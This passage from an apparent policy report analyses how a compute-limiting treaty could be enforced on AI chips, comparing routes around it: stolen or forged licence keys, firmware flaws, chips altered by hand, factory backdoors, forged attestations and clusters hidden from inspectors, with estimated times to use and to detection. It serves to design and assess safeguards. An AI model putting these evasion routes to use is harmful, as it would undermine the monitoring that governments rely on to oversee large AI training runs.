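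Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and "aren’t an immediate threat to the public". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely.

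*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. If forging a signature took that much computing power, the owners of large AI clusters, whom chip licences are meant to restrain, would be among those best placed to do it.

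Specialists disagree about what the NSA's advice implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He bases this on the advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency already recommended larger curves and would have written much the same list without a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm's absence from its recommendations does not mean that the algorithm is insecure. Hurst is right that the public wording can't settle the question.

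Petrie's main design for chip licences uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The paper does not specify a curve, and designers could choose a larger one or a different method. No public evidence shows that anyone can forge a licence or a firmware signature for a chip, but chip designers have good reason not to assume that one algorithm will stay secure for a chip's whole working life.

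Most organisations can adopt post-quantum methods by changing their software. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Circuits that can check only one kind of signature cannot switch. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

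Petrie proposed putting several kinds of block on each chip in case a mathematical discovery made one kind of signature forgeable. The forged signatures would then unlock only some of the blocks, and the rest would still halt. Some blocks could check post-quantum signatures. These are much longer (the smallest version of the main new standard uses 2,420 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature), but a data centre could easily handle the extra traffic. The larger circuits needed to check them would be a bigger drawback. Johnson also reports that Anthropic has separately published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though they are not serious enough to stop using them.

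Other blocks could avoid signatures. In one version, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each month the block requests 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper who had recorded every answer would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2^25 possibilities at one attempt per second would take about a year.

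Blocks like these would still work if every signature scheme failed, but they again require the chip to hold secrets that someone could extract. The authoriser would also have to keep a list of every block's digits, and a thief who copied the list could answer any request. Mixing designs therefore protects well against a mathematical discovery, but it helps against theft only if different organisations guard the different secrets.

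### How close on-chip control is

Neither Congress nor Nvidia yet requires anything like Petrie's switch. The Chip Security Act covers only the location of exported chips, and it would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its requirement, as Rehman explains. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of bills restricting chip sales to China to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

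Bill Foster, who cosponsors the act, plans a stricter bill in the new year. Newsroom America reports that it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and that someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the operating licence a treaty would use, although under an American law the keys would remain under American control.

Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to track their chips with its Fleet Intelligence software. The rule covers "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It estimates their locations from server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*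 (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date. The article also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

The location check could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that it had moved from a declared site to a warehouse across town. The check also doesn't stop a chip from working or limit what the chip trains. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses such checks as a way to enforce export controls. O'Gara and colleagues treat location checks and licensing as separate mechanisms, though a regulator could combine them and deactivate chips found in a forbidden country. A thief with a chip's attestation key might defeat the location check by answering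 from a computer located where the chip is supposed to be.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that hardening the technology could take as little as 18 months, and that time has passed. But the estimate assumed a serious effort by the chip companies, and the American debate is still mostly about finding chips. CNAS also suggested that a firmware update could bring an early form of licensing to exported chips sooner, without new hardware. Its security would depend on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key and on existing chips that were not built to resist tampering by their owners.

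## Firmware flaws and physical tampering

A host that can't steal or forge a licence can still attack the chip that checks it. It could look for a firmware flaw that lets it skip the check, or it could alter the hardware. The number of chips an attack unlocks matters more than how hard the attack is to carry out once. Chips of one model run the same firmware, so a host that finds a usable flaw can unlock all of them about as fast as it can install software. Altering hardware usually unlocks only one chip, and technicians must repeat the work for each additional chip. But if someone plants a weakness during design or manufacture, every chip in the production run will have it.

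No chip yet enforces a limit on training, so nobody has broken such a control. The evidence comes from the protections on games consoles, graphics cards and servers. The makers of these devices had less at stake than the parties to a treaty would, but the people who broke those protections also had far less money than a government.

### How a chip checks its firmware

Most advanced chips check their firmware through a process called secure boot. When a chip powers on, it runs a short program that the factory fixed in read-only memory, known as the boot ROM. This program runs the next piece of firmware only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. That firmware checks the piece after it in the same way, and so on until the whole system is running. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot, based on keys that the factory fuses into the chip. If an owner edited the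 firmware to remove a licence check, the signature would no longer match and the chip would not run it.

Firmware with a valid signature can still contain flaws. The manufacturer can sign a corrected version, but the old version's signature remains valid, so an owner could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Designers prevent this with rollback protection. The chip stores a minimum version number, which updates can raise but nothing can lower, and rejects any older firmware.

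Rollback protection only helps once the owner has installed the update, and an owner who wants to break the limit will not install it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests forcing updates through licences, with an authoriser refusing to renew the licence of a chip with outdated firmware. This should work against an owner who has not yet exploited the flaw, but one who is already using it to skip the licence check doesn't need a renewal. Publishing a correction also helps attackers find the flaw. If chips had to update every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, a host might have most of that time to work out what was fixed and exploit it.

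The cheapest on-chip control would adapt the counters that already record how many operations an H100 performs. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

No update can correct the boot ROM. Designers make it unchangeable because an attacker who could rewrite it could remove the check that all later checks depend on. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, if the fixed code has a flaw, devices stay vulnerable after the flaw becomes public, and their owners may have to replace them. A bank would probably replace them, but a host that wanted to train a forbidden model would keep the old chips.

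### Nvidia's console chip and its mining limiter

In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra chips, one of which runs the Nintendo Switch games console. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the flaw let people run any software on a locked console. The method required physical access to the console, but it worked on every Switch sold until then, nearly 18 million by the end of that March. The factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM before a chip left, but nobody could make them afterwards. Nintendo responded by selling revised consoles, as HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reports, but the consoles people already owned kept the flaw.

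Temkin had planned to withhold the details until June, but published early because someone else had disclosed the flaw. Another group was already working on custom firmware that used the same or a very similar flaw. A government that found such a flaw in a licensed AI chip would have good reason to keep it secret until it needed the chips.

The Tegra case is a good guide to how hard a boot-code flaw in an AI chip would be to repair, since AI chips also start from code that nobody can change. It is a poorer guide to how often such flaws would occur, because the parties to a treaty could spend years reviewing a few thousand lines of boot code, which a console maker has little reason to do.

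Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is closer in purpose to a limit on training, because it was meant to stop owners from using their chips for one kind of computation. In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that ran at half speed when mining Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Its head of communications said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that the company also said going back to an older driver would not restore the speed.

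Within weeks, Nvidia itself had defeated the limiter by releasing a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Some other checks in the driver still worked, so not every miner got full speed.

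Outside programmers later removed the limiter from other cards, and owners only had to install a program. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, about a year passed before the mining company NiceHash released software that fully unlocked the RTX 3080 Ti, though some owners of other cards saw no improvement. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon said every card in the series was either fully or 90 per cent unlocked.

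Detecting mining from a card's workload is harder than checking a licence, and Nvidia risked little more than annoyed customers if its limiter failed. But under a treaty, one careless release by an honest manufacturer, like Nvidia's accidental driver, could unlock as many chips as a stolen firmware-signing key. The parties could reduce this risk by giving all signed firmware an expiry date and having engineers from several countries test each version before anyone signs it.

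### Attacks on attestation in server chips

Server processors from Intel and AMD have protected areas meant to hide data even from the people who run the machine. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device they built for under $1,000 to extract secret keys from these areas, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. With the keys they could forge attestations. Nvidia's protection for work on its AI chips relies on the same processors, so the researchers could also run AI jobs without the protection and still pass the attestation check.

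The attack affects recent products, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts WireTap, a similar attack on older Intel chips, at under 45 minutes.

Neither company treats this as a fault it must repair. Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a repair would require changes to the processor, and calls waiting for one "not realistic as of 2026". The companies' position is defensible when a trustworthy cloud firm guards the building, but under a treaty the building's owner is the suspected attacker.

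The researchers forged statements about chips but did not unlock any, because there was no licence to bypass. They also had to fit a device to each machine they attacked. If a treaty's register tied every attestation key to one machine, a host would have to repeat the work on each machine it wanted to lie about.

That protection disappears if machines share a secret. MITRE cites research on the Siemens S7-1500 line of industrial controllers, in which every device held the same secret material. An attacker who extracted it from one device could make altered firmware that all the others would accept, so a physical attack on a single device could affect as many devices as a firmware flaw. Designers of AI chips can avoid this by giving each chip its own secrets or by storing no secrets on the chips.

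Attackers can sometimes forge attestations without physically touching the machine. In 2026 researchers described a flaw called Fabricked that let a dishonest cloud company forge reports from AMD's server chips, with an attack that worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a notice about a firmware flaw that matches this description, lists fixes that the company has released or plans to release. Fabricked would have been much easier than TEE.fail to use on thousands of machines, but it was also much easier to fix, at least when the machines' owners wanted to fix it.

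### How long it takes to alter 10,000 chips

Suppose a host has 10,000 chips and 50 workbenches, and the technicians at each bench can free one chip a day. Freeing all the chips would take 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 days. Nobody has published a measured time for freeing a licensed AI chip, so the figures below only illustrate how much the total time depends on each assumption.

| Change to the assumptions | Time needed |
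|---|---|
| None | 200 days |
| One week per chip | 1,400 days |
| 45 minutes per chip, working round the clock | 6 days |
| One day per server of eight chips | 25 days |
| 500 workbenches | 20 days |
| Half of all attempts ruin the chip | 400 days, using 20,000 chips |
| Only 1,000 chips | 20 days |

The time per chip matters most and is the hardest to predict. WireTap took 45 minutes to get a key from a server, and editing the circuits of an advanced chip would surely take much longer. A government could buy more workbenches, but it might struggle to find hundreds of people with the skill to use them.

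The host could start a run before every chip was ready. After 20 days in the original example, it would have 1,000 working chips, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit but far too few for a run a hundred times larger. Having to alter chips one at a time is therefore a serious obstacle to a very large run but a weak one to a run just over the limit.

The sum also leaves out the time needed to develop the method. Development could take years and ruin many chips, but a host could do it quietly in a laboratory with a few dozen chips before tampering with the rest.

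### Which attackers a chip must withstand

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the licence check, or disguise their work as something permitted. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically, using equipment anyone can buy. Some of it measures a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out its secrets. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits.

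Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle stop companies, but that nothing is certain to stop a government laboratory. Ansari still considers it economically implausible for even a government to edit thousands of chips one by one. That seems too confident. If unlocking each chip cost $10,000, 10,000 chips would cost $100 million, which a government might gladly pay for a model it expected to be decisive. A shortage of time and skilled technicians would probably limit it more than the money.

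Ansari uses these tiers to argue that a treaty doesn't need unbreakable chips. The chips should make cheating cost companies and private groups more than compliance would, and any attack by a government should leave marks that inspectors can find, as breaking a nuclear inspector's seal does. Engineers can build a casing that shows damage much more easily than one that withstands a state laboratory, so this standard could be met sooner. But it is no use against an attacker who doesn't try to hide, and inspectors must still check the casings. If the chips were spread over thousands of buildings, inspectors would have to do much of the travelling that on-chip controls were supposed to spare them.

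Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about current chips. They expect on-chip mechanisms to have "irreparable design flaws" that let owners bypass them, unless governments make a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Their judgement rests partly on the industry's record. Lone researchers with small budgets have several times defeated the security hardware of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data and check firmware. Specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are very hard to persuade to give up speed for security.

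Baker and colleagues also report more encouraging evidence from iPhones. In the early and mid-2010s, people commonly removed Apple's restrictions from their own phones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. The comparison is relevant because Apple had to secure the phones against their owners, as a treaty would have to secure chips against theirs. However, most iPhone owners want the updates. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that existing chips may turn out to be secure enough, and that governments could replace them over a longer period while relying on other checks.

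Tamper evidence does not address the main worry, that a host will exploit a firmware flaw, because the host can do so without opening the casing. Inspectors could find every seal intact on chips that had been training a forbidden model for months. They would need another way to check what the firmware was doing, and they could not rely on the chip's own attestation, which might be false.

### Weaknesses planted in the factory

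Ansari considers a planted backdoor a more serious option for a government than editing finished chips. An engineer at the design company or the factory could add a small circuit that turns off the licence check when it receives a secret signal. Every chip in the production run would have this circuit, and anyone who knew the signal could turn off the check on all of them without opening any.

The plotter would have to act years ahead, because the chips must be designed, made and delivered before the backdoor is useful. It would also need help inside a company whose engineers check one another's work. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would be more likely to suspect a backdoor in them, while the United States would have similar doubts about chips that China designed and made itself. Either country might also suspect that a hidden circuit would disable a rival's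 chips (denial) instead of freeing the plotter's own (breakout).

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes auditing the design and then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits. Sampling works poorly when a host has altered only a few chips, but a backdoor added at the factory is in every chip, so any one of them contains the evidence. Destroying 100 chips would cost only about $3 million at the price Baker and colleagues use.

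A few extra transistors are hard to recognise among 80 billion. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its design files is an open research problem. If the plotter put the backdoor in the design itself, the chip would match the files. Inspectors would then have to understand the design as well as check the chip against it, and companies guard their designs closely.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor that enforces the rules separate from the sealed enclosure around it, partly so that different parties can design and make them. A corrupt supplier of one would then not control the other.

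### Sealed enclosures and redundant circuits

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip, its memory and the enforcement processor inside an enclosure fitted with sensors. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the enclosure would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs attestations. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses on it, because erasing the key would stop the chip from producing credible attestations but not necessarily from computing. The sensors and the erasing system would have no connection to the enforcement processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely and destroy a country's chips.

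A sensor that must always be on needs a battery, which may fail. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deriving the chip's key from physical measurements of the enclosure each time the chip starts. If someone has cut or drilled the enclosure, the measurements change and the chip can't recover the key. This would protect the chip even when it has no power.

Any enclosure that destroys its chip in response to tampering will sometimes do so by accident. If one in 1,000 did so each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. The owner could probably tolerate that loss, but ordinary repairs would become harder, because a technician who opened an enclosure to replace a faulty part would trigger it.

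Nobody has yet built such an enclosure for AI chips that could withstand tampering by a government. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The leaders ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing models eighth in importance. Engineers still have to design and build this module, which would protect models from thieves rather than enforce a treaty, but would need much the same kind of casing.

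Petrie's off-switch relies on its many licensing blocks instead of a casing. Designers would place each block so close to the circuits it controls that a clumsy edit would ruin both. If a chip had 1,000 of these blocks and a technician needed ten minutes to disable each of 500, one chip would take about three and a half days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take nearly two years on 50 workbenches. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats a government that attacks openly as a more ambitious test.

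Repetition gives much less protection against mistakes in the design. If all the blocks are copies, they share any logical flaw, and an owner who found one could use it to defeat them all. The manufacturer could not correct the flaw, because the blocks are hardwired. Putting several different designs on each chip reduces this risk, as it does for flaws in the mathematics of signatures.

Ansari also doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors leaves enough room for protection against measurement attacks. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have learned that hiding a circuit's power use and detecting interference take extra space, power and design effort, and the published design makes little allowance for these. The objection is fair, but it applies less to Petrie's main design, which holds no secret key. Measuring that block would reveal nothing useful, although it would still need circuits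 to detect interference. The alternative blocks that store secrets would need the full protection.

The chip probably has room for it. If each block grew tenfold to 400,000 transistors, 1,000 blocks would still take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Designers would have to include fewer blocks or use more of the chip, and test a more complicated circuit that they could never correct.

### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

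AI systems now find firmware flaws that human reviewers have missed for years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an unreleased model helped its researchers find and repair a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that most server firmware is based on. Google's AI had independently found the same flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

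According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), Google's system flagged the UEFI boot flaw in May, and Anthropic's model, working only from the source code, found it in early September. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine with secure boot still switched on. The flaw dated from April 2008, and by early December 2026 nobody had reported an attack that used it.

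The flaw was in server firmware, not in an AI chip, and it could not have unlocked a licence. But it let an attacker bypass the kind of check that firmware-based licensing would depend on. The discovery is also unlikely to be a one-off. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of Anthropic's Mythos model had uncovered flaws in classified American systems.

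Defenders can use the same models. Two companies found the EDK II flaw while looking for faults to repair, and a treaty's engineers could search their own firmware before releasing it. AI can also help secure a chip's design before the chip is made. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how engineers use language models to identify what a design must protect, plan tests and suggest countermeasures, with part of an open-source Nvidia accelerator as its case study. Petrie and colleagues want their enforcement processor to be fully open source so that every country can audit it. Publishing the design would also let attackers search it with AI, but hostile governments might well obtain it anyway.

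Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how quickly owners install fixes. Anthropic expects the EDK II fix to take months to reach machines in use, even though almost all their owners want it. Under a treaty, a host could use its own model to search the firmware for flaws, keep the results secret and decline the next update.

Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in the boot ROM and other fixed circuits only until the factory starts production, while attackers can use it to search for flaws as long as the chips work. A chip made in 2027 and still running in 2032 would have to withstand attacks by five years of better models, and nobody could change its fixed code. The parties could keep that code very short, so that engineers might prove mathematically that it does what they intended, and have rival governments search it for flaws with their best models before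 production begins.

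## Time to usable computing power and time to detection

A government that knew of a firmware flaw could disable the controls on thousands of chips in an afternoon, though it might have spent years looking for the flaw. Seizing a data centre takes less preparation but more time once the police arrive. A fair comparison must assume the same chips in both cases and specify when timing begins.

### 100,000 chips at one site

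Suppose the chips, of whatever kind, together match the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, so together the chips perform 10^20. At that rate, they reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest in 2025, takes them about 58 days.

That speed is probably optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. That would take 102 days on 100,000 chips, which implies a little over half the assumed speed. Outsiders might therefore have nearly twice as long to react to a large run as the figures below suggest.

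Grok 4 is still the largest run that Epoch AI lists, but companies may have trained bigger models without saying so. The computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the 100,000 chips 290 days. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on the length of a run at about nine months, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and finish sooner. An agreement that slowed research would weaken this reason to wait, so a host might accept a longer run.

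Data centres have grown too. Epoch AI lists one site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. Whoever controlled it could pass the draft's limit in 24 minutes and finish a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 41 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects the largest sites to keep growing quickly. The largest in December 2025 could have repeated the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. By the end of 2027, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to repeat it more than 225 times a month.

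The two countries most likely to seize a site differ greatly in how much computing power a single site offers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of its capacity, so the same run would take about 14 times as long at Horinger.

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a host in 2026 could match the largest model of 2025 with a third of the computation, which would take the 100,000 chips 19 days. The host would need the full 290 days only if it wanted to match the largest models of 2026.

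### The same chips at 100 sites

Now suppose the chips are spread across 100 buildings, with 1,000 in each. One building alone would need 11.6 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost 16 years to reach 5 × 10^26. Dispersal would therefore do little to prevent a run just over the limit, but it would rule out a very large one unless the buildings could work together.

Ordinary training would not work across separate buildings because the links between them would be too slow. Researchers have been developing methods that need much less communication. In one family, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. In the latest version, from Google DeepMind, a central program merges the changes once enough sites have sent theirs, so fast sites don't have to wait for slow or broken ones.

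*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Models trained this way performed almost as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks against 64.4 per cent.

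Loosely linking groups of chips also reduces the time lost to hardware failures. In another simulation, with 150,000 chips, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that a single tightly linked system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 99 per cent for 16 loosely linked groups. But the paper's physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

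Published training runs spread across multiple sites are still far smaller than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the largest at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half the draft's limit, and expects efficiency to fall as a run spreads over more sites. If 100 sites could cooperate but wasted half their computing power, the 58-day run would take 116 days, so dispersal would only slow a large run that it once would have prevented.

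Ownership would still matter. A government could order 100 companies on its territory to link their sites, but a company with one site would have only its own 1,000 chips.

### Preparation and execution

Time to usable computing power starts with the first hostile act, but with a stolen key or a firmware flaw it isn't obvious which act counts as the first. A thief might copy a key in one year and use it in another. It helps to split the time into preparation and execution. Preparation covers everything a party does while the chips are still under control, such as stealing a key, looking for a flaw or assembling a team. Execution begins with the first step that frees any chips and ends when enough of them are working together for the forbidden run.

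Whether a seizure or a stolen licence-signing key provides usable chips sooner can depend on when the count starts. Suppose a host needs two months to prepare a seizure and a week to carry it out, while another government needs two years to steal a key but only a day to issue forged licences and restart its machines. The seizure then produces usable chips about 67 days after the decision to cheat, and the stolen key about 731 days after. If the count starts only when the host moves to seize the site or the other government begins forging licences, the seizure takes seven days and the forgery one. These durations are assumptions, but the order would reverse for any key that is slow to steal and quick to use.

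A government in a hurry would care about the total time, including preparation, and might prefer to seize a site. Other governments would care more about how long execution takes, because they are unlikely to see the preparation. A government would be faster by either measure if it already held a key when the agreement began, or if its AI systems found a usable flaw within weeks.

Long preparation gives accomplices more time to talk. If each has a 2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten people informs during a two-year theft is 33 per cent. For 50 people preparing a seizure over two months, it is 15 per cent. The search for a firmware flaw may be harder to detect than either, since it looks like ordinary security research and the engineers need not know why their employer wants the flaw.

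### When other governments would find out

Other governments would learn of an open seizure the same day, because the inspectors would either report it or stop reporting. If a host removed chips secretly, inspectors would probably find out at the next count. With monthly counts, a host that moved the chips the day after a count would have about 30 days. If it took 1,000 chips and needed two weeks to install them elsewhere, they would pass 10^24 FLOP on day 26, four days before the inspectors returned. Counting every three weeks would reveal the loss a few days before the chips reached that total. Even then, the count would show only that the chips were missing, and settling a dispute over them could take much longer. The dispute over Megaspeed's chips has lasted more than a year.

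Inspectors might never notice undeclared work on declared chips if the run was small, such as one of 10^24 FLOP, which would use 0.4 per cent of the site's monthly capacity. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy every chip for 58 days, so all declared work would have to stop or be faked.

The theft of a licence-signing key might be discovered only through the key's use. In the Microsoft case, the State Department noticed the intruders about a month after the break-ins began, but those intruders had to connect to Microsoft's servers, which kept logs. A government that forged licences for chips in its own buildings would not have to contact anyone, and could keep requesting genuine licences to avoid suspicion. Detection would therefore probably take longer than a month. Forging licences through a mathematical discovery or exploiting a firmware flaw would be just as hard to detect.

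Altering chips by hand is slow enough to give inspectors several chances to catch it. But in the earlier example with 50 workbenches, the first 1,000 chips were ready after 20 days. They could have passed the draft's limit on day 32, so a quarterly check of the casings might come too late.

### Signals from outside the chip

Once a party can forge attestations, inspectors can no longer rely on what the chips report. Forgery would remove only one of the six kinds of check that Baker and colleagues describe. The other five are taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

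Electricity use is the best clue to a large hidden site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, though they warn that a state might generate this secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s) in its test, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, so it doesn't stand out.

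A host could also hide a cluster behind an existing industrial load. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers an industrial site with its own power plant. The site frees 32 megawatts, enough for about 25,000 H100s, by cutting its production or electricity exports by a fifth, but export meters, production statistics and emissions reports would record the drop.

Dividing a hidden cluster makes each part harder to recognise but gives inspectors more chances to find one at random. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If one hidden site stood among 30,000 candidates, inspectors would have to visit 28,500 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With 100 hidden sites, about 900 random visits would give the same chance of finding at least one, though finding one would not stop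 the other 99. The real number of candidates is larger because chips can also be hidden in factories.

These methods are meant to find undeclared buildings. Chips freed by a stolen key may be in a known data centre that was already busy, so its location and power use need not change. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. If a system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest sites each day, inspectors responsible for 100 honest sites would have to investigate five false alarms a day.

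A power meter would be more useful if licences allowed much less computing than the chips could do. Inspectors could then compare a site's electricity use with its licensed work, and a large excess would be suspicious even if every chip reported being idle. Traffic between sites is a weaker clue because a distributed run might need less than a gigabit a second, which a large data centre could easily carry alongside its other traffic.

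Insiders may be too slow to expose a short run. At the 2 per cent rate, the chance that at least one of 50 accomplices informs is 15 per cent during a 58-day run but only 3 per cent during an 11.6-day run. Intelligence agencies might learn of a run sooner, but Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find it hard to check what an agency tells them, so a government that was certain of a breakout could still fail to persuade its allies.

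### The routes compared

No monitored AI site or licensed chip exists, so none of the times in the table is measured. Entries marked P are inferred from a precedent, and those marked A are assumed. Time to detection is counted from the start of execution.

| Route | Preparation | Execution | Detection | Chips freed, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host seizes the site | Months (A) | Days if prepared, otherwise up to months (A) | Same day (P) | 100,000 (A) |
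| Host removes chips secretly | Months (A) | Two weeks (A) | Next count, up to a month (A) | 1,000 (A) |
| Host does undeclared work on site | Weeks (A) | Hours (A) | Months or never (A) | Equivalent of 1,000 (A) |
| Stolen or forged licences | Months to years (A) | Hours to a day (A) | A month or more (P) | Up to 100,000 (A) |
| Firmware flaw | About a year (P) | Hours to days (P) | Only when use shows (A) | All of one model (P) |
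| Chips altered by hand | Years (A) | 20 days for 1,000, 200 days for 10,000 (A) | Next check of the casings (A) | 1,000 to 10,000 (A) |
| Backdoor planted in the factory | Years (A) | Hours (A) | Only when use shows (A) | Up to 100,000 (A) |

This comparison omits military strikes because they don't free any chips for use. The one-year estimate for a firmware flaw comes from Nvidia's mining limiter, which was much easier to break than a chip built to enforce a treaty would be. The one-month estimate for a stolen key comes from the Microsoft case alone and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate for seizure is firmer, since it is hard to imagine a government expelling foreign inspectors without the inspectors' governments noticing.

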